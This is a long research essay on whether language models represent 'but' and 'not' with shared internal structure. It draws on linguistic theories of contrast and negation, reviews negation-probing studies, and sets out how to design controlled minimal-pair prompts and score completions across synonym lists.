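# Whether language models represent contrast and negation with shared internal structure

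## What "but" and "not" mean, and what it would be for a model to share them

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Small words can change those probabilities a great deal. After "The film was dull and the acting was", most readers would expect something like "bad". Replacing "and" with "but" makes "good" more likely than "bad", and so does keeping "and" but adding "not" at the end. Because the two words have similar effects here, we can ask whether the model uses the same internal structure for both or reaches similar predictions in separate ways.

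Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of trained models, have examined negation and words like "but" separately. No published study appears to compare the two inside one model, so answering the question requires a new test. Designing one starts with what the words mean, because linguists disagree about how closely "but" and "not" are related.

A contrastive connective, such as "but", "however", "yet" or "although", is a word that joins two statements and marks a contrast between them. Negation is an expression, usually "not", that reverses the truth value of what it applies to. A completion is what a language model predicts will follow a prompt.

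### What "not" does

Logicians treat negation as an operation that reverses truth values. If A is true, then not-A is false, and if A is false, then not-A is true. Not-not-A therefore has the same truth value as A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) starts from this operation, but most of its discussion of natural language concerns how ordinary speech departs from it. Two of these departures bear directly on what a model is likely to predict.

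"Socrates is wise" and "Socrates is not wise" are contradictories, meaning that exactly one of them is true. "Socrates is wise" and "Socrates is unwise" are only contraries, because both are false if he is neither wise nor unwise. People nevertheless tend to interpret a contradictory as the stronger contrary. When told that the soup is "not good", most people take it to be bad, although average soup is also not good. For a similar reason, "not unhappy" is weaker than "happy", despite the logical rule that two negations cancel out. So a model that treats "not good" as close to "bad" may be following how people use the phrase rather than its logical meaning.

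The other departure is that people mostly use "not" to deny something that has already been suggested or assumed. "My wife is not pregnant" is a strange thing to say out of nowhere. Psycholinguists have found that readers process a negative sentence more easily when the thing denied was at least plausible. For example, "a whale is not a fish" is easier to process than "a whale is not a bird". This isn't part of the truth conditions of "not", but it means that negation, in use, usually comes with an expectation that somebody holds or might hold, which makes it somewhat like "but".

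### What "but" adds to "and"

"The player is tall, but agile" is true exactly when the player is tall and the player is agile. On the standard view, as described in *Contrast and the structure of discourse* (Toosarvandani 2014), "but" has the same truth conditions as "and" but conveys something more, here the suggestion that tall players tend not to be agile. If that suggestion is wrong, the sentence is odd but not false. The suggestion disappears if the speaker replaces "but" with "and". If the speaker keeps "but", it sounds contradictory to add, "in fact, there is no reason to expect a tall player not to be agile". The philosopher Paul Grice called this kind of meaning a conventional implicature. The words themselves convey it, but it isn't part of what the speaker strictly says. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* lists "but", "even", "still" and "yet" among the words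 that trigger one.

The truth conditions of "but" and "not" therefore have nothing in common, since only "not" reverses a truth value. If there is anything for a model to share, it has to be contrast, which comes in at least three forms.

In the denial of an expectation, as in "the hotel was cheap but good", the first statement P leads one to expect that the second statement Q is false, and then Q turns out to be true. Toosarvandani writes the expectation as p ⇒ ¬q, where the arrow means a tendency that allows exceptions. The implication has to be weak because if cheapness strictly ruled out quality, the sentence would contradict itself. The formula contains a negation, which is the main reason for suspecting a link between "but" and "not". To understand the sentence fully, a reader has to infer "not good" from "cheap" and then give up that inference.

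The words alone don't determine where the expectation comes from. hellog's *等位接続詞 but の「逆接」* (2025) quotes the grammar of Quirk and colleagues, which pairs "John is poor, but he is happy" with "John is rich, but he is happy". Both are fine, though the second needs a speaker who thinks of wealth as a source of misery. Sometimes the expectation concerns an unstated third proposition rather than the second clause. In "We were hungry, but the restaurants were closed", the hunger is a reason to think that the party ate, and the closed restaurants are a stronger reason to think that they didn't. If p and q are the two clauses and r is "we ate", then p ⇒ r and q ⇒ ¬r, with the implication from q the stronger. That is why "therefore, we didn't eat" is a natural continuation and "therefore, we ate" is not.

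Plain opposition, as in "she is tall but he is short", works differently. Toosarvandani imagines a game show contestant who has to guess the heights of two people behind curtains. The contestant can say that one is tall but the other is short without suggesting that one person's height is evidence about the other's. Some linguists have tried to reduce this use to the denial of an unstated expectation, such as that both people are tall. Toosarvandani grants that this reading is often available but denies that it always is, citing a medical text in which the body tolerates serum from its own species but rapidly eliminates serum from another. The text does not lead readers to expect that the body tolerates all serum. Plain opposition also involves negation, though in a different place. In one standard definition of contrast, by the linguist Andrew Kehler, a property holds of one thing and its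 negation holds of another. In the example, the property is being tall, and "short" supplies its negation.

The third form is correction, as in "not tea but coffee". The speaker replaces one description with another, without implying that tea would normally mean no coffee. This form requires an explicit negation. "Liz doesn't dance, but sing" is a correction. Without the negation, "Liz dances, but sings" can only be read as denying an expectation, which requires an unusual context, such as an audition where every dancer so far has been tone deaf.

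Each use of "but" involves some reversal of polarity, but the reversal is an inference in one, a pair of antonyms in another and a literal "not" in the third. A model could therefore treat "but" and "not" alike in corrections, where the two words constantly occur together, and differently everywhere else. The same sentence can also have different uses in different contexts, so the sentence alone is not always enough to identify the use.

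### Languages with two words for "but"

Spanish "pero" and "sino" are not interchangeable, and neither are German "aber" and "sondern". "Sino" and "sondern" introduce corrections, while "pero" and "aber" mark the denial of an expectation. *Deux mais* (Ducrot, 1978), which summarises work with Jean-Claude Anscombre, illustrates the difference with two dialogues. In the first, someone wants information about Portugal and plans to ask a man she thinks is Portuguese. The reply is that he isn't Portuguese but Brazilian, and won't be able to help, which takes "sino" or "sondern". In the second, she wants to know about the Portuguese language. The reply is that the man isn't Portuguese, but he is Brazilian, and so can probably help after all, which takes "pero" or "aber". The man is Brazilian in both dialogues, but the first reply corrects a mistake about his nationality, while the second denies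 the expectation that he can't help because he isn't Portuguese.

Anscombre and Ducrot went further and tied "aber" and "sondern" to two functions of "not". In descriptive negation, the speaker reports that something isn't so. In polemic negation, which the linguist Laurence Horn later called metalinguistic negation, the speaker objects to what somebody has said or might say, on any grounds, including the choice of word. "We don't like coffee, we love it" is a typical case of polemic negation, since the speaker does like coffee. According to Anscombre and Ducrot, the "not" before "sondern" is always polemic, and a "not" before "aber" is always descriptive. Horn adopted the pairing but held that the negation before "sondern" is only typically metalinguistic. If they were right, kinds of contrast would be systematically connected to kinds of negation, and one could look for that connection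 in a model.

von Klopp (1993), in *Negation*, argues that the pairing fails in both directions, mostly with examples from Swedish, which has "men" where German has "aber" and "utan" where German has "sondern". One passage describes a man called Aron for whom writing was no longer a duty "utan" a liberation. There is nobody to object to. The text hasn't claimed that writing was still a duty, and an author who disliked an earlier sentence could simply have changed it. In the opposite direction, a Swede in Britain translates "do you take sugar?" word for word, which in Swedish comes out as asking whether the other person steals sugar. The answer is that the speaker doesn't *steal* sugar, "men" usually has a little in coffee. That "not" is an objection to wording if anything is, and yet the "but" for descriptive negation follows it. Anscombre and Ducrot had foreseen a case of this type, a reply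 on the pattern of "No, it's not probable, but it's still possible", and argued that the opening "no" does the objecting and leaves the later "not" free to describe. von Klopp answers that the reply is just as good without the "no".

These examples seem to refute "always". They are weaker evidence against Horn's "typically", which allows exceptions before "sondern", though Horn allowed none for "aber". *A set of semantic and pragmatic criteria for descriptive vs. metalinguistic negation* (Moeschler, 2018) reverses the pairing, matching the "sondern" kind of "but" with descriptive negation and the "aber" kind with one type of metalinguistic negation. On that account, "Abi is not beautiful, but gorgeous" belongs with "aber", since being gorgeous entails being beautiful. Ducrot had classed a sentence of the same form, "he is not intelligent, but (truly) brilliant", with "sondern". Since specialists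 classify the same kind of sentence in opposite ways, it would be rash to base an experiment on this classification.

A narrower, grammatical link remains. "Sondern" and its Swedish counterpart "utan" need an explicit negation before them, and a negative prefix isn't enough. A Swede can say "not practical, *utan* complicated" but not "impractical, *utan* complicated". In *But and Negation*, von Klopp (1994) adds that the clause after "sondern" usually can't contain a main-clause "not" of its own. A German can say that something is not difficult "sondern unmöglich" (impossible) but not "sondern nicht möglich" (not possible), although the two phrases seem to mean the same. Von Klopp concludes that negation in natural language does not correspond to a truth function. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one construction; one could just as well keep the truth function and say that "sondern"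 restricts what may follow it. For a language model, the restriction means that the written word "not" predicts a coming "but" in corrections, and a model can learn this from word patterns without any notion of reversal common to the two words.

Ducrot also guesses at why so many languages, including French and English, use one word for both kinds of "but". On this hypothesis, the speaker opposes the listener in both uses. A correction opposes what the listener said or might have said, and the other "but" opposes the conclusion the listener would draw. Ducrot gives no test of this, but the rejection of something the reader already has in mind is about the best candidate the linguistics offers for what a shared representation might represent. It also fits "not", which people often use to deny a possibility already under consideration.

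English speakers use "but" throughout, and Toosarvandani argues that it is one word with related senses. Persian has separate words for a father's brother and a mother's brother, but this doesn't show that English has two words "uncle" that sound alike. Both uses of English "but" also come from a single Old English preposition, "bútan", meaning "outside". A set of English sentences containing "but" therefore mixes different uses, and an experimental result averaged over the set may hold for one use and not another.

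### What goes on inside a language model

Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. "But" and "not" are normally one token each, though a longer or rarer word may take several.

At its output, the model produces a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of token i is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all tokens j, where zᵢ is the logit of token i. The difference between two logits therefore determines the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities. If the logit for "good" is 2 higher than the logit for "bad", "good" is e², or about 7.4, times as probable.

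The layers, typically dozens of them, come in between. At each layer, the model holds a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, for each token. This vector is called the token's activation at that layer. Each layer computes something from the activations it receives and adds the result to them, so information builds up from layer to layer. After the last layer, the model compares the final token's activation with a stored vector for each word in the vocabulary, and a better match gives that word a higher logit.

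Most current models are transformers, in which attention heads move information from one token to another. Each layer has many heads. For the current token, each head computes weights over that token and the ones before it, then copies some information from the tokens with large weights. This is how a "not" or "but" several words back can affect the current prediction. The other main part of a layer, the feed-forward network, works on each token's activation separately.

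A direction is a vector in activation space that researchers take to represent a concept. They usually compute it by averaging the activations from texts that have some property and subtracting the average from texts that lack it. They then measure how strongly the concept is present by how far an activation lies along the direction. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from activations, such as whether the sentence so far contains a negation. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it.

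### Three strengths of sharing

A word has an effect only relative to a baseline. The baseline for "but" is "and", and the baseline for a sentence with "not" is the same sentence without it. Two prompts that differ only in the word under study are called a minimal pair, and the change in scores or activations from the baseline is called the shift. The claim that a model shares something between contrast and negation could then mean any of three things.

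The weakest is similar completions. The shift from "but" and the shift from "not" raise and lower the same words.

A stronger claim is that the presence of either kind of word can be read from the activations along a common direction. If so, a probe trained only on negation, for example, would also detect contrast.

The strongest form of sharing is a common cause, where one component produces both effects and disabling it removes both. The term "shared representation" makes sense only in this case, since it means an internal direction, feature or component that the model *uses* for both contrast and negation. Only a causal intervention can establish this kind of sharing, by changing the activations during a run and checking whether the output changes.

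The weakest claim does not imply the strongest. "The film was dull but the acting was good" and "The film was dull and the acting was not good" end with the same word but give opposite judgments of the acting. "But" makes "good" likely by changing the expected judgment, whereas "not" keeps that judgment (the acting was bad) and changes the word needed to express it. A model could predict "good" in both sentences using two computations with no step in common.

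Two words can have the same effect on a model's completions and share a direction in its activations without sharing a cause, as a toy model shows. Suppose an activation has three numbers, each written by a different component, and the score of "good" over "bad" is the sum of the first two. "Not" adds (1, 0, 1) to the activation and "but" adds (0, 1, 1). Each raises the score by 1, so the completions are the same. A probe that reads the third number detects either word without error, so the words also share a direction. Disabling the component that writes the third number changes neither effect, because the score doesn't depend on that number. Disabling the component that writes the first number removes the effect of "not" and leaves the effect of "but" unchanged. An experimenter who had only the completions and a probe could not discover that the two effects have separate causes.

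The definition of a common cause must exclude components that only promote a particular answer. If "but" and "not" both make "good" more likely, both must have moved the activation towards the stored vector for "good" by the last layer. Cancelling that movement would remove both effects, but this would show only that both led to the same word. A shared representation must act before the answer has formed, and it must do the same thing when the answer is "open", "late" or "guilty" instead of "good".

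Dissimilar completions are also inconclusive. They count against sharing, but a component might contribute to the effects of both "but" and "not" while other parts of the model, which respond to only one of the two words, make the completions differ.

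## Building prompts that isolate contrast and negation

Good minimal pairs for "but" and "not" are hard to build because changing a word can alter a prompt's length or grammar as well as its meaning.

Replacing "but" with "and" changes the meaning while keeping a connective in the sentence. Deleting "but" would be simpler, but the shift would then also include the effect of removing a connective. For this reason, *When Do Discourse Markers Affect Computational Sentence Understanding?* (2023) replaced connectives with others of a different meaning, and found the largest effects for "but". *Is Incoherence Surprising?* (2021) also replaced connectives, for example "however" with "since", and measured how improbable the unchanged remainder of the passage became.

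"And" can also join contrasting clauses, as in "she is tall and he is short". *Pragmatic competence of pre-trained language models through the lens of discourse connectives* (2021) found that when two older models, BERT and RoBERTa, predicted the wrong connective, they tended to predict "and", probably because it fits almost anywhere. Measuring the shift from "and" to "but" may therefore understate the effect of "but".

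For "not", the affirmative baseline should ideally have a filler word where "not" would go.

### The two-by-two set

Including or omitting "not" and choosing "and" or "but" gives four prompts from the template "The cafe is [not] cheap, and/but the food is ___". The right completion depends on why the speaker mentions the price.

| Prompt | If cheapness counts in the cafe's favour | If cheapness suggests low quality |
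|---|---|---|
| The cafe is cheap, and the food is | good | bad |
| The cafe is cheap, but the food is | bad | good |
| The cafe is not cheap, and the food is | bad | good |
| The cafe is not cheap, but the food is | good | bad |

Suppose the speaker is adding up reasons to go. Let v be +1 if the first clause is praise and −1 if it is a complaint, and let c be +1 for "and" and −1 for "but". The expected judgment of the food is v × c. "Not" changes the sign of v and "but" changes the sign of c, so each word alone turns "good" into "bad", and the two together restore "good". The last prompt is especially useful because a model that merely became more negative at every "but" or "not" would predict "bad" there even more strongly than with either word alone.

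Under the other reading, every sign is reversed. "The cafe is cheap, but the food is" is the most open of the four, since "terrible" and "surprisingly good" are both sensible endings. "The cafe is not cheap, but the food is" is probably the least open, because most people would say "good". A model that predicts "excellent" after "cheap, but" hasn't made a mistake. If half the items in a set favor one reading and half the other, the effects can average to zero even though the model responds strongly to every item.

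An opening sentence such as "We are deciding whether to eat here again" favours the first reading. Another solution is a first clause with only one plausible implication. "The waiters are [not] friendly" works better than a clause about cheapness, since few people take friendly waiters as a sign of bad food. The experimenter can then ask people to complete the prompts and keep the prompts whose completions largely agree. Psychologists call the share of people who give a particular word its cloze probability.

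The first clause should also express a clear judgment, so that "but" has a sentiment to reverse. In *The Inner Sentiments of a Thought* (2023), the emotional tone predicted from a model's activations sometimes swung from one extreme to the other at "but". In other sentences, it stayed close to neutral until "but", then rose or fell depending on what came before.

In the cafe prompts, "not" is in the first clause, unlike in "the acting was not good", where it changed the wording without changing the judgment. Both "not" and "but" now change the expected judgment of the food, so their effects are easier to compare.

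### Why a bare sentence is not enough

Researchers had already run into the problem of open answers when testing negation alone. *What BERT is not* (Ettinger, 2019) adapted a 1983 study of people's brain responses to sentences such as "A robin is a bird" and "A robin is not a tree". BERT is a masked model, which fills in a blank using the words on both sides of it, though here all the informative words came before the blank. It gave the true word a higher probability than the false one in every affirmative sentence but in none of the negative ones. For example, it gave "bird" a higher probability than "tree" after "A robin is not a".

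*Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (Kassner and Schütze, 2019) found much the same with tens of thousands of negated sentences. BERT's top completion was "fly" for both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___". The paper concluded that the models mostly filled the blank with words associated with the subject and ignored the negation.

Ettinger acknowledged that the negative prompts are "highly unconstraining", since there are countless things a robin is not. She therefore compared only the probabilities of "bird" and "tree". On a few more natural sentences, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ___", the larger BERT model preferred the true word in every negative case. Ettinger suspected that such statements were more common in the training data.

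In *Context Matters*, Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022) objected to the whole method, arguing that a sentence without context does not determine what should follow "not". Someone might say "birds cannot fly" while looking at ostriches, or when quoting a mistake to correct it. People have more reason to say this than "birds cannot breastfeed", although only the latter is true of birds in general. A model that predicts "fly" may have learned what people tend to deny, which is usually something plausible, as the psycholinguistic work on whales and fish suggests.

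This is a good objection to the robin sentences, but it doesn't excuse every failure. "Madrid" is a wrong answer to "What is not the capital of Spain?" in any context. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, put questions like this to recent models. When a model had answered the ordinary question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one 37% to 71% of the time, depending on the model.

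Gubelmann and Handschuh addressed this by supplying a context that rules out one particular word. After "Petra is an architect who doesn't like to sail. However, she does like to ___", almost any verb will do except "sail". They took the verb from the model's own predictions about what such a person likes to do, so that the model would otherwise be likely to produce it. Their best model, a version of RoBERTa with further training, repeated the verb in about 8% of negated prompts and 52% of affirmative ones. They thought this justified saying that the model understands negation.

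### The Self-Contained Negation Test

Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2023), in *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set*, repeated part of that experiment and found that the prompts differed in more than negation. The negated version said that Petra "doesn't like to sail", but the affirmative version said that she "tries to sail as often as possible" instead of "likes to sail". Some negated prompts also contained "However", and some affirmative ones "So". This seriously confounds a comparison of "but" and "not", because the contrastive connective appears only in negated prompts. It is like testing the cafe prompts "not cheap, but" and "cheap, and" without the other two.

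The scoring also had a problem. In one affirmative version, RoBERTa-large repeated the verb only 32% of the time. In the other 68% of cases, avoiding the verb after a negation didn't show that the model was responding to the negation, since it also avoided the verb without one.

Their replacement uses one pair of sentences, each either affirmed or negated: "Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. She is happy to ___." For each model, they kept only the combinations of name, profession and verb for which the model repeated the verb when both sentences were affirmative. The repetition rate therefore starts at 100%, and they measured how far it drops when they change the sentences. One negation, in either sentence, rules the verb out, so the drop should be large. With two negations ("doesn't like to smoke", "isn't happy to"), repeating the verb is natural again, so the drop should be small,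 as it should be in another control that adds "very" instead of "not". The drops, in percentage points, were as follows.

| Change to the prompt | Drop should be | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "isn't happy to" | large | 3.6 | 44.7 | 27.7 | 64.7 |
| "doesn't like to" | large | 1.2 | 16.5 | 66.9 | 82.8 |
| both negations | small | 1.5 | 9.7 | 12.1 | 43.5 |
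| "very happy to" | small | 25.5 | 42.9 | 23.3 | 26.0 |

In the last row, adding "very" to the second sentence affected BERT-large almost as much as adding "not", so most of its apparent response to negation may have been to the extra word. This control is essential because only prompts with 100% repetition were kept, so any change, even a meaningless one, can only lower the rate.

A further control tested whether the models connected the two sentences. Jessica's dislike of smoking rules nothing out if the second sentence is about somebody else, so the drop should disappear. For RoBERTa-large, negating the first sentence produced a drop of 64.1 points when both sentences used the same name and 1.9 points when the second named another person of the same gender. RoBERTa-base failed this control because its drop was only 12.6 points even with the same name.

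Kletz and colleagues concluded that only RoBERTa-large behaved roughly as it should. That is a little generous, since it dropped 43.5 points with both negations. These were small masked models from 2018 and 2019, so the scores are weak evidence about current models, which predict from left to right. Controls still matter, though, because models that passed the basic test failed once somebody checked what else could have produced the result.

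Each of these controls has a counterpart in the cafe prompts. Replacing "and" with "plus" changes the connective without adding contrast, so the effect of "but" has to be clearly larger than the effect of "plus". "The cafe is not cheap, but the food is" corresponds to the double negation. Ending the prompt with "and the weather today is ___" tests whether "not" acts through what it says about the cafe, since the price of the coffee should hardly matter there. This ending is less useful for "but", because readers may look for a contrast after "but" even between unrelated facts.

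### The remaining controls

Adding "not" to a prompt shifts every later word by one token, so a difference in the activations could come from position alone. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, avoided this by putting "indeed" in the affirmative prompt, so that "an animal that is indeed an amphibian" has the same length as "an animal that is not an amphibian". Yoon and colleagues compared each word with the same word in the other prompt, skipping the inserted word rather than adding a filler. This lines up the words, but it doesn't control for the presence of an extra word.

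"Indeed" would be a poor filler in the cafe prompts because people often use it to concede a point before a "but" ("it is indeed cheap, but..."), so a prompt meant to be neutral would already suggest a contrast. "Very" and "quite" don't have this problem, though they change how cheap the cafe is. It is safest to try several fillers and trust only the results that hold for all of them.

A difference between the effects of "not" and "but" might also reflect their distance from the blank. If each word and the comma are one token, "not" is seven tokens before the blank in the cafe prompts and "but" is only four. Changing the second clause to "but on most days the food is" puts "but" seven tokens back as well, and the baseline becomes "and on most days the food is". Activations need to be compared at a common position, and the last token of the prompt is the obvious choice. In *"Not" is Not Lost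 in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) read activations both at that token and at the negated verb.

Using a single sentence frame is risky because small changes in wording can greatly change the results. When Kletz and colleagues changed "she likes to" to "she does like to" in the 2022 prompts, the rate at which BERT-large repeated the forbidden verb rose from 3.3% to 58.3%. Zhou and colleagues put each of their 162 questions into four frames, including a plain statement and a question with the start of an answer. One of the four, "Something that is an animal and not an amphibian is", would be unsuitable here because it adds "and" to the test of negation.

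The number of items also matters. The original robin set had only 18 pairs of sentences. *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story* (Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky, 2023) introduced two sets of at least 750 pairs each. Adding "not" changed the smaller BERT model's top completion in 17% of the original pairs, but in 54% of one new set and 36% of the other. The original set had made the model look less responsive to "not" than it was, though a changed completion isn't necessarily a correct one.

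A model may complete a sentence about a famous restaurant from what it has read about that restaurant, whatever the connective. An invented name, such as "Torvel's", prevents this, and *WUGNECTIVES* (Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues, 2025) uses invented entities to test connectives. But models can still handle negation poorly when the names are invented. All eight models that Yoon and colleagues tested changed their answers in response to negation less often on one set of questions about invented people than on a set about real-world facts. This is probably because the answer to a question about an invented person has to come from the accompanying text, and the model can simply copy it from there.

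A model may copy words from any context sentence in its prompt. *Language models are not naysayers* (Truong, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) found that wrong completions became much more common when the affirmative statement came just before the negated one. The opening sentence of a cafe prompt therefore shouldn't contain "good", "bad" or any other word the experimenter will score. "Cheap" is less of a problem, since it appears in all four prompts.

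Automatic methods for inserting "not" also need checking. Yoon and colleagues had a language model review 126,756 negated prompts and discarded 21,708 of them. The most common fault was a "not" that didn't apply to the whole statement, so the prompt didn't mean the opposite of the original.

Finally, the set should exclude the corrective "not X but Y", as in "not tea but coffee". Because the two words often occur together in corrections, a model that has just read "not" may already be predicting "but". Its activations could then resemble those produced by an actual "but", and the experimenter would mistake a common phrase for a shared representation. Giving the second clause its own subject and verb avoids the correction, as in "The cafe is not cheap, but the food is good". German would use "aber" for the "but" in this sentence and "sondern" for the one in "not tea but coffee".

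The sequence "not cheap, but" is common in its own right, so the experimenter should compute the direction for negation using only the prompts with "and", and the direction for contrast using only the affirmative prompts. The experimenter can then test both directions on the prompt that contains "not" and "but". Reading the activations at the end of the prompt also helps, because the connective has appeared by then and the model no longer has to predict it.

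## Scoring completions and averaging over synonyms

An experimenter has to turn the model's probabilities for a cafe prompt into a score before comparing "but" with "not", and the choice of score can change the result.

### Scoring a single word

The simplest score is a word's probability, which also depends on every other word because all the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that after "The waiters are friendly, and the food is", a model gives "good" a probability of 0.30 and "bad" 0.10. With "but" in place of "and", it gives them 0.15 and 0.05, because "mostly" and "usually" have become more likely. An experimenter would conclude from "good" alone that "but" makes negative completions more likely, and from "bad" alone that it makes them less likely.

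The log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability. It measures changes as ratios, so doubling a probability adds 0.69 whether it rises from 0.01 to 0.02 or from 0.40 to 0.80. This makes rare and common words comparable, but it can exaggerate changes in words that the model almost never produces. A rise from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand adds 2.3, slightly more than a rise from 0.1 to 0.9. The log-probability still depends on the rest of the vocabulary, and in the example it falls by 0.69 for both words.

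The logit difference between two words avoids this dependence, since it reflects only the ratio of their probabilities:

z(good) − z(bad) = log p(good) − log p(bad)

In the example, the difference is log 3, or about 1.10, with either connective, so the shift is zero. But the logit difference ignores every word except those two. It would also be 1.10 if their probabilities were 0.0003 and 0.0001 and some other word were far more likely. And if "but" moved probability from "bad" to "terrible", the difference would rise, as though a positive completion had become more likely. Combining the scores of several synonyms is meant to solve this last problem.

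### How synonyms compete

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) described the general difficulty. A concept usually has several wordings, or surface forms, which share a limited amount of probability. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". But it gave "U.S. of A." a lower probability than "Canada", because few people use that wording.

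Holtzman and colleagues drew their main evidence from COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects. One question is whether "The bar closed because" should continue with "it was crowded" or "it was 3 AM". GPT-3 gave "it was crowded" the higher probability, although it is the less plausible reason. "It was 3:30AM" is as good a reason as "it was 3 AM", but GPT-3 gave it a log-probability of about −20, against −16, which makes it about 55 times less probable. Holtzman and colleagues then put the reason first and scored the same words, "the bar closed", each time. The log-probability was about −12 for both times of day.

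They concluded that competition is the main reason raw probability does badly on such questions. Their example is convincing, but the accuracy figures are weaker support. Reversing the questions removes the competition, yet raw probability became more accurate for only four of the eight models, with one unchanged and three slightly worse. Reversal also makes some sentences less natural, so this test can't clearly confirm or rule out their conclusion.

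Their own remedy was to divide an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral fragment, such as "because" alone. On COPA, this raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model from 85.2% to 89.2%. For minimal pairs, however, the correction does nothing. If q is the probability of "good" after the neutral fragment, the corrected shift from "and" to "but" is

log [p(good after "but") / q] − log [p(good after "and") / q]

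and q cancels. A word that is rare in both prompts has the same handicap in both. Competition distorts a shift only if synonyms respond differently to the change of connective, as when "terrible" gains at the expense of "bad".

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, showed that competition among synonyms cannot change which answer ranks first if the probability left for other strings is smaller than the gap between the top two answers. Suppose a model gives "whirlpool bath" 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, leaving 0.10 for other strings. Even if all of those strings were synonyms of "puddle", its total would reach only 0.45 and it would still lose. In open prompts like the cafe ones, the leftover probability is usually far too large for this guarantee to apply.

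Listing the permitted answers in the prompt can reduce the leftover probability. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that this worked in six models, with nearly all the probability going to the listed answers when the options were lettered. But accuracy didn't always rise with that probability. On a broad set of exam questions, the rank correlation between the two was 1.00 for FLAN-T5, a model with extra training in following instructions, and −0.84 for OPT 30B, which was trained only to predict text. Adding "Choose good or bad" to the cafe prompts would therefore reduce the leftover probability but might change the task. It would also put the scored words in the prompt, where the model could copy them. It is safer to leave the prompt alone and combine the synonyms' scores afterwards.

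### Four ways to combine synonyms

Let p(w) be the probability of word w after a given prompt, and let n be the number of words in a concept's list. Suppose a model assigns 0.10 to "bad", 0.05 to "awful" and 0.05 to "terrible" in one concept's list, and 0.15 to "expensive" in another's. The table compares the two concepts, then adds a fourth synonym, "dire", to the first list with a probability of 0.0001.

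| Score | Formula | "bad", "awful", "terrible" | "expensive" | With "dire" added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best word | max p(w) | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Sum | Σ p(w) | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.2001 |
| Mean probability | (1/n) Σ p(w) | 0.067 | 0.15 | 0.050 |
| Mean log-probability | (1/n) Σ log p(w) | −2.76 | −1.90 | −4.38 |
| The same, as a geometric mean | exp[(1/n) Σ log p(w)] | 0.063 | 0.15 | 0.013 |

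Only the sum ranks badness above expense. It is also the only one of the four that is the probability of an event, namely that the next word is on the list. The words are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add. Adding "dire" to the list hardly changes the sum but cuts the geometric mean to a fifth of its value, even though the model's predictions are the same.

The sum depends on how complete the lists are. If the list for expense also contained "pricey" with a probability of 0.06, expense would total 0.21 and again have the higher sum. Wiegreffe and colleagues pointed out that it is usually impossible to list every synonym, since a vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens and many are partial synonyms. An experimenter can at least compile both lists with equal care.

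Some of these differences disappear when the score is a shift between two prompts. The logarithm of the mean probability is the logarithm of the sum minus log n, and log n is the same in both prompts, so the mean and the sum give identical log shifts. Using only the best word is less reliable because that word may be "bad" in one prompt and "terrible" in the other.

The shift in mean log-probability is the average of the individual words' log shifts, so a word's rarity no longer matters in itself, but a rare word's shift counts as much as a common word's. Suppose "but" halves the probabilities of "bad", "awful" and "terrible" and quadruples that of "dire", from 0.0001 to 0.0004. The sum falls from about 0.20 to 0.10, a log shift of −0.69. The mean log-probability falls by only 0.17, because the rise in "dire", which the model would almost never produce, cancels most of the effect.

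Researchers who train models to predict concepts have used both formulas. *Beyond Tokens* (Iyer, Somani and colleagues, 2026) uses the mean log-probability of a noun's synonyms as the training target, while *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* (Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani, 2026) uses the logarithm of their summed probabilities. A model can score well on the sum by giving one suitable synonym a high probability, whereas the mean log-probability penalises it for giving any word on the list a low probability, even an awkward one. That penalty may be useful in training, but in measurement it makes the score depend too much on the least suitable word.

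Shani, Vreeken and Shahaf (2023), in *Towards Concept-Aware Large Language Models*, grouped BERT's completions into clusters and ranked each cluster partly by its most probable member and partly by how often a member recurred across paraphrases of the prompt. Human raters gave the words in the top cluster an average score of 95%, against 84% for BERT's top completion. The paraphrases and the removal of rare completions could account for some of that gain. Scoring by the best word keeps a long list from scoring higher just because it is long, but it doesn't recover the probability split among synonyms, as the first row of the table shows.

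A word may also belong to several concepts. *Conceptizer* (Zheng and Shani, 2026) divides each word's probability equally among its concepts before summing. After "practice the following sun", one model gave "safety" and "protection" about 32% each, but the concept containing both words received only 5.2%, because "safety" belonged to 9 concepts and "protection" to 22. This division keeps the total probability at 1 across 9,061 overlapping concepts, but it is unnecessary for two lists that share no words.

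For the cafe prompts, then, the best score is probably a logit difference between concepts. If G is the list of favourable words and B the list of unfavourable ones, the score for a prompt is

D = log Σ p(w in G) − log Σ p(w in B)

The shift for "but" is D for the prompt with "but" minus D for the prompt with "and". As with two single words, the rest of the vocabulary cancels out of D, so the experimenter should also report how much probability falls on neither list. If the lists cover 60% of the probability after "and" but 5% after "but", the shift in D describes only a small part of the connective's effect. *Neural Language Models Learn the Contextual Distributions of Dependency Structures* takes the same kind of sum over a grammatical category. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) calls the probability outside the lists "unexpressed mass"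 and treats it as a sign of incomplete coverage.

### Variants and words of several tokens

Some competing forms differ only in spelling. When Iyer and colleagues gave an ordinarily trained model the text "This word has appeared in 53", its top five predictions were all versions of "articles", differing in number, capitalization and spacing. Many tokenizers treat a word with a space before it as a different token from the same word without one. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) uses consistent formatting and leading spaces to handle this. The cafe prompts should end at "is", with no space after it, and the lists should contain the tokens that begin with a space.

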